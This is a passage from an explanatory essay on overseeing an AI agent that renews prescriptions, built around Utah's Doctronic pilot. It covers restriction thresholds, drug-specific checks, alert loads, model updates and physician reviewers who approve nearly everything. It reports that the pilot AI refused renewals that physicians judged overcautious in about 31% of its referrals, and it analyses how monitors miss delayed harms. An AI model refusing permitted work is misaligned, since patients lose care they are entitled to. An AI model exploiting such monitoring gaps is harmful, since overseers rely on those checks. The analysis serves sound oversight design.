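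The best argument against restricting an agent early is that blocking useful work also does harm, which hardly anyone reports. For example, nobody files an incident report about a security flaw that a blocked agent would have fixed. Phillips and Goodman note that Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug, disappeared from the market and was later rehabilitated, although Hill thought that wrongly restricting such a drug would do no great harm. They also criticise rules that forbid something until it is proven safe, because those rules also base the decision on ignorance. Many signals are false alarms, so an operator who withdrew an agent after every signal would rarely have it running.

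Both arguments fit into the cost comparison used earlier for holding an action. Here, a response is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is to blame is above the response's cost divided by the harm it would then prevent. In the growth example, two more months of use would cause another 800 harms. At €500 each, that is €400,000:

| Response for two months | Cost | Harm prevented if the agent is to blame | Worthwhile above |
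|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | €20,000 | €200,000 | 10% |
| Withdrawal | €240,000 | €400,000 | 60% |

If the operator thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent is responsible, it should narrow the agent's permissions now but not withdraw the agent yet. The operator should also count the harm that whoever takes over the work might cause. If staff would make the same mistake half as often as the agent, withdrawing the agent prevents only €200,000 of harm and costs more than it could save.

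This favours small, reversible steps early, but restrictions can spread beyond what the evidence supports. CAST studied people who had recently had a heart attack, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied its result to many other heart conditions without direct data. A company that stops an agent from editing one database after a loss could easily end up barring it from every database. Each restriction should therefore state which tasks it covers, when it ends, and what results would justify tightening or lifting it, such as lifting it after 300 replays without a lost record.

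## A worked example: an agent that renews prescriptions

An agent that renews repeat prescriptions approves a few more weeks of tablets each time. Depending on the drug, a wrong approval can do harm within days or only after years, so the operator has to set several horizons for this one kind of action. Utah already uses AI for this work, so its rules are a realistic starting point. A dagger (†) marks each number invented for the example, but not results calculated from those numbers.

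### The Utah pilot

In January 2026, Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the 12-month agreement that both sides signed in October 2025. The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. If something looks wrong, a physician takes over.

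Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Later descriptions differ from this. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first limit as 250 requests for each group of medicines, not 250 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second phase will sample only 10% of cases.

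Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. For an agent that handles 10,000† renewals a month, that would mean up to 120 dangerous ones a month. Physicians can also only find mistakes that are recognisable on the day.

Nonalgorithmic reports, using data that local journalists obtained, that the pilot received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 cases (0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% of the completed ones), two physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is little reassurance about slow harms, since a patient who received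 a 90-day supply on the first day would only just have finished it.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report any patient harm it becomes aware of and to review clinical outcomes once a year. The final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. A patient who gets a 90-day supply on the agreement's last day will still have two thirds of the tablets left when that report is due.

In April, members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That review addresses the risk of an obvious mistake well, but not the risk that a prescription is right today and wrong in two months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan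 Smith, on how often patients' circumstances have changed after six months.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed separate schedules for some riskier drugs:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Blood thinners (apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel) | Questions about bleeding and painkillers before every renewal; 30 days' supply at first; physician visit around day 90, then review twice a year |
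| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months, including a check of bone density |
| Short steroid courses | No automatic renewal |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Blood test within 30 days of the first renewal; physician visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide and other heart rhythm drugs | Removed from the list |

These rules are much closer to what delayed harms require because each drug gets its own dates. Flecainide was one of the drugs that raised deaths in the CAST trial.

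### Four harms and their timings

The agent in this example also renews prescriptions for two drugs that aren't on Utah's list. Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis, and patients take it once a week. Taking the same dose daily can shut down the bone marrow and kill the patient. Amiodarone controls an irregular heartbeat but can damage the thyroid and the lungs.

The rules for apixaban and long-term steroids come from Utah's proposals. The timings for methotrexate and amiodarone follow common clinical practice.

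| Harm | Latency | Point of no return | Check before renewal | Running total | Follow-up window | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly methotrexate issued as daily | Days | The second day's dose | Whether the number of tablets fits one dose a week | Tablets supplied per week | The supply plus 2 weeks† | The pharmacist, before handing over the tablets |
| Bleeding from apixaban taken with ibuprofen | Weeks | The bleed | Questions about painkillers, bruising and planned operations; recent blood tests | Days on both drugs | The supply plus 1 week† | A physician, the same day† |
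| Thyroid or lung damage from amiodarone | Months to years | Permanent scarring of the lungs | Thyroid and liver tests from the past 6 months, a chest X-ray from the past year, any new cough | Months on the drug and total dose | The whole treatment plus 1 year | The patient's cardiologist, within a week† |
| Bone loss from repeated steroid courses | Builds up with each course | The first fracture | All steroid prescriptions from the past 12 months | Number of courses and total dose | 2 years† after the last course | The family doctor, before the next course |

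Methotrexate fails the timing rule, $C + R < P$. If the patient collects the tablets today and takes a wrong dose tomorrow, a review at the end of the week is too late. Doctors can still treat an overdose then, but recovery becomes less certain with each day. The check before renewal needs no forecast, because the number of tablets distinguishes a weekly dose from a daily one. At 15 mg per dose, or six 2.5 mg tablets, a four-week supply is 24 tablets for weekly use and 168 for daily use.

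For apixaban, the danger may begin after the renewal. A patient can answer every question truthfully and then buy ibuprofen the next day, and the purchase won't appear in the pharmacy's prescription record. The agent can't ask again until the next renewal. If patients start taking ibuprofen at random times, the average wait until that renewal is 15 days with a 30-day supply and 45 days with a 90-day supply. An operator can therefore change the time to the next check by changing the length of the supply, without modifying the monitor.

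Short supplies triple the number of renewals, which gives patients more chances to run out. The Utah memo cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Interrupting apixaban raises the risk of a stroke, so holding the renewal is also dangerous. When the agent refers such a case to a physician, the patient may need a few days' tablets while waiting. Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval.

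Harm from amiodarone is slow to correct because the drug leaves the body slowly. About half of it remains two months after the patient stops taking it, and a quarter remains after four. If tests are six months apart, ten months can pass between the first detectable damage and the point at which most of the drug has gone. Lung damage can progress faster than that, so the agent should also ask about a cough or breathlessness at every renewal.

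The agent also needs to obtain the test results. A Surescripts record lists which drugs a patient collected but contains no thyroid tests or X-rays. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May the state decided to recommend, but not require, access to patients' full medical records, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor whose records the AI could use. It also pointed out that busy clinics often renew prescriptions without looking at recent tests, which is a fair defence of the pilot against ordinary practice. But the state conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. An agent without test results should not renew amiodarone.

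In the steroid row, the harm depends on the total dose. Under British asthma guidance, three or four short courses a year are enough to put a patient at risk of side effects throughout the body, so the agent could alert the family doctor at the fourth. It also has to include long-term use in the total. The American College of Rheumatology classes people who take 5 g or more in a year as having a very high risk of fractures. A patient on 10 mg of prednisone a day† takes 3.65 g a year. If a short course is 40 mg a day for five days†, or 200 mg, seven courses would bring the total to 5.05 g. Under Utah's proposals the agent could never renew a short course by itself, but it would still have to count the courses that doctors prescribe.

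### Why one risk score doesn't work

An operator might prefer a single score, such as the probability of serious harm within a fixed period, with one threshold for all drugs. The table compares two periods. All its percentages are invented†.

| Renewal | Serious harm within 30 days | Serious harm within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate issued as daily | 50% | 50% |
| Apixaban with daily ibuprofen | 0.5% | 15% |
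| Apixaban alone, correctly prescribed | 0.2% | 10% |
| Amiodarone without tests for a year | 0.1% | 8% |
| Fifth steroid course in a year | 0.01% | 4% |

The correct apixaban prescription scores higher than the last two renewals over both periods. Any threshold low enough to flag the amiodarone patient who hasn't been tested would also flag every patient on apixaban. Apixaban causes some bleeding even when prescribed correctly, and patients accept that risk to avoid a stroke.

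A better score would measure only avoidable harm, by subtracting the risk of the best available treatment. That could put the five renewals in a sensible order, but no one could tell from it what to do or how soon. The methotrexate prescription must not leave the pharmacy. The amiodarone patient needs a blood test and an X-ray, and can usually keep taking the tablets until the appointment. A patient on long-term steroids can become seriously ill if the supply stops suddenly. So the agent needs four checks with separate deadlines, even if an operator later combines their results to decide which alert a physician should read first.

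### The load at 10,000 renewals a month

Early results from Utah allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and at least one physician agreed with 97% of these recommendations. The AI declined to renew the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals overcautious. If that share applies to all referrals, then of every 100 requests, about 70 were rightly approved and 9 were referred unnecessarily. The false positive rate is therefore 9 in 79, or about 11%.

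The table compares this with a rate of 1%†. It assumes that 50† of the 10,000 renewals are dangerous, which is close to the rate in Utah (13 in 2,317). It also assumes that the agent's checks detect 90%† of the dangerous renewals and that a physician spends six minutes† on each alert.

| | 1% false positives† | 11% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous renewals flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless renewals flagged | 100 | 1,095 |
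| Alerts a month | 145 | 1,140 |
| Correct alerts | 31% | 4% |
| Physician hours a month | 15 | 114 |

Reviewing a random 5–10% of renewals, as Utah plans for its final phase, would add 50 to 100 hours. Reviewing all of them would take 1,000 hours, the work of more than six full-time physicians. An operator can afford to review every renewal in a small pilot, but probably not in a service that charges $4 a renewal, as Doctronic does.

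The operator also can't learn from the sample what happened to patients later. To find out, someone could phone 200† randomly chosen patients a month, some time after their renewal. At ten minutes† a call, this would take about 33 hours a month. If 1%† of patients had been harmed and never reported it, the calls would uncover about two such cases a month.

One way to cut the load is to make the agent less cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it had refused needlessly. But those physicians judged each case on the information available that day. Before loosening a check that guards against a delayed harm, the operator should follow some of the newly approved patients for the whole follow-up window.

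Besides the usual details of an action, each renewal's record needs the dose, the number of days supplied, the answers to the screening questions and the date of the last relevant test. The number of records open for follow-up at any time is the number created each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay open. With 100† methotrexate renewals a month and a six-week window, about 140 records are open. Amiodarone may account for only 50† renewals a month, but 3,000 records are open if they stay open for an average of five years†. If all 10,000 records created each month are kept for six years†, the total is 720,000, which takes up less than 1.5 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes† per record.

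The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision the AI makes, but it exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A doctor who treats a bleed two months later might therefore have no easy way to find out what the patient told the chatbot.

### When patients change pharmacy

Suppose a patient with asthma has a steroid course every two months†, and the agent alerts the family doctor at the fourth course within a year. The alert should come six months after the first course. But the agent stores the total under the patient's customer number at the pharmacy, so when the patient changes pharmacy after the third course, the count starts again at zero. The alert then comes at the seventh course, six months late. If the patient changes pharmacy again before then, the alert doesn't come at all.

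The operator sees fewer alerts and could mistake this for good news. The problem shows more clearly in patients who are recorded as new but have almost certainly taken amiodarone before. Doctors start the drug at a high dose and reduce it after a few weeks, but these patients' first recorded prescriptions are for the lower dose.

There should be one total per patient, and the agent should treat a missing history as unknown instead of zero. Utah's pilot checks a national database before each renewal, which helps, although the agreement requires this check to find the latest prescription rather than to add up past doses. The problem could also arise between AI services. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. If each service kept its own total, a patient who used two could exceed a limit without either service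 detecting it.

### When the model changes in mid-window

Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines and safety settings. Suppose a new version goes live on 1 July and asks about painkillers less carefully, which doubles† the rate of bleeding among the patients whose prescriptions it renews. Before the update, there were 12† bleeds a month. All patients receive 90-day supplies†, so most of those taking apixaban in July still have tablets that the old version approved. On average, the new version has renewed the prescriptions of one sixth of patients in July, half in August and five sixths in September:

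| Month | Bleeds expected without the change | Bleeds expected with it |
|---|---|---|
| July | 12 | 14 |
| August | 12 | 18 |
| September | 12 | 22 |
| October | 12 | 24 |

Bleeds increase gradually over three months, although the cause was sudden, so an operator looking for a jump on 1 July won't find one. By the end of August there have been 32 bleeds instead of the expected 24, and chance would produce a total that high about 7% of the time. Grouping patients by the version that approved their current tablets gives a clearer result. The new version's patients have had 16 bleeds instead of the expected 8, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

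This grouping doesn't work for amiodarone. If the company updates the agent every three months†, eight versions will have renewed a patient's prescription over two years, and no single version will have caused the lung damage. The operator can still find out which versions renewed the drug without a recent test.

An update also weakens the evidence from earlier reviews. Utah sets its phases by the number of patients since the launch, so a version that goes live after the 1,250th patient is reviewed only through the monthly sample, however different it is. The operator could run each new version on a few thousand stored requests before release and have physicians examine every case in which its decision differs from the old version's.

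### When reviewers approve nearly everything

At a false positive rate of 11%, a physician who approves every flagged renewal without reading it is right 96% of the time. The other 4% are dangerous, but some of the harms won't appear for months, so nothing corrects the habit. One symptom is that reviewing time falls while the number of alerts stays the same. If physicians spend 30 seconds† on each alert instead of six minutes, the monthly total drops from 114 hours to less than 10.

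High agreement between physicians and the AI is harder to interpret. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That result could come from two careful reviewers or from two who approve everything. The Utah physicians seem to have been paying attention, since the first reviewer asked for more information in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended.

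The pilot's 97% figure, however, counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or the second physician accepted it. Suppose each physician independently accepts 20%† of dangerous renewals. At least one of them would then accept $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of dangerous renewals, so adding a second physician makes the count less strict. Operators should also publish the share of renewals to which either physician objected. The true rate of mistakes probably lies between that share and the 3% of renewals that neither physician accepted.

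The operator can test the reviewers directly by planting 20† faulty requests a month among the alerts, such as daily methotrexate, or apixaban for a patient with black stools. If a reviewer approves one, the operator cancels it before it reaches a pharmacy. If reviewers catch only six, the operator can't rely on their review to prevent those harms. The pharmacist is then the last safeguard against the methotrexate error. With apixaban, the next chance to notice the danger may be the next renewal, up to 90 days away, so the operator should shorten the supply until the reviewers catch more.
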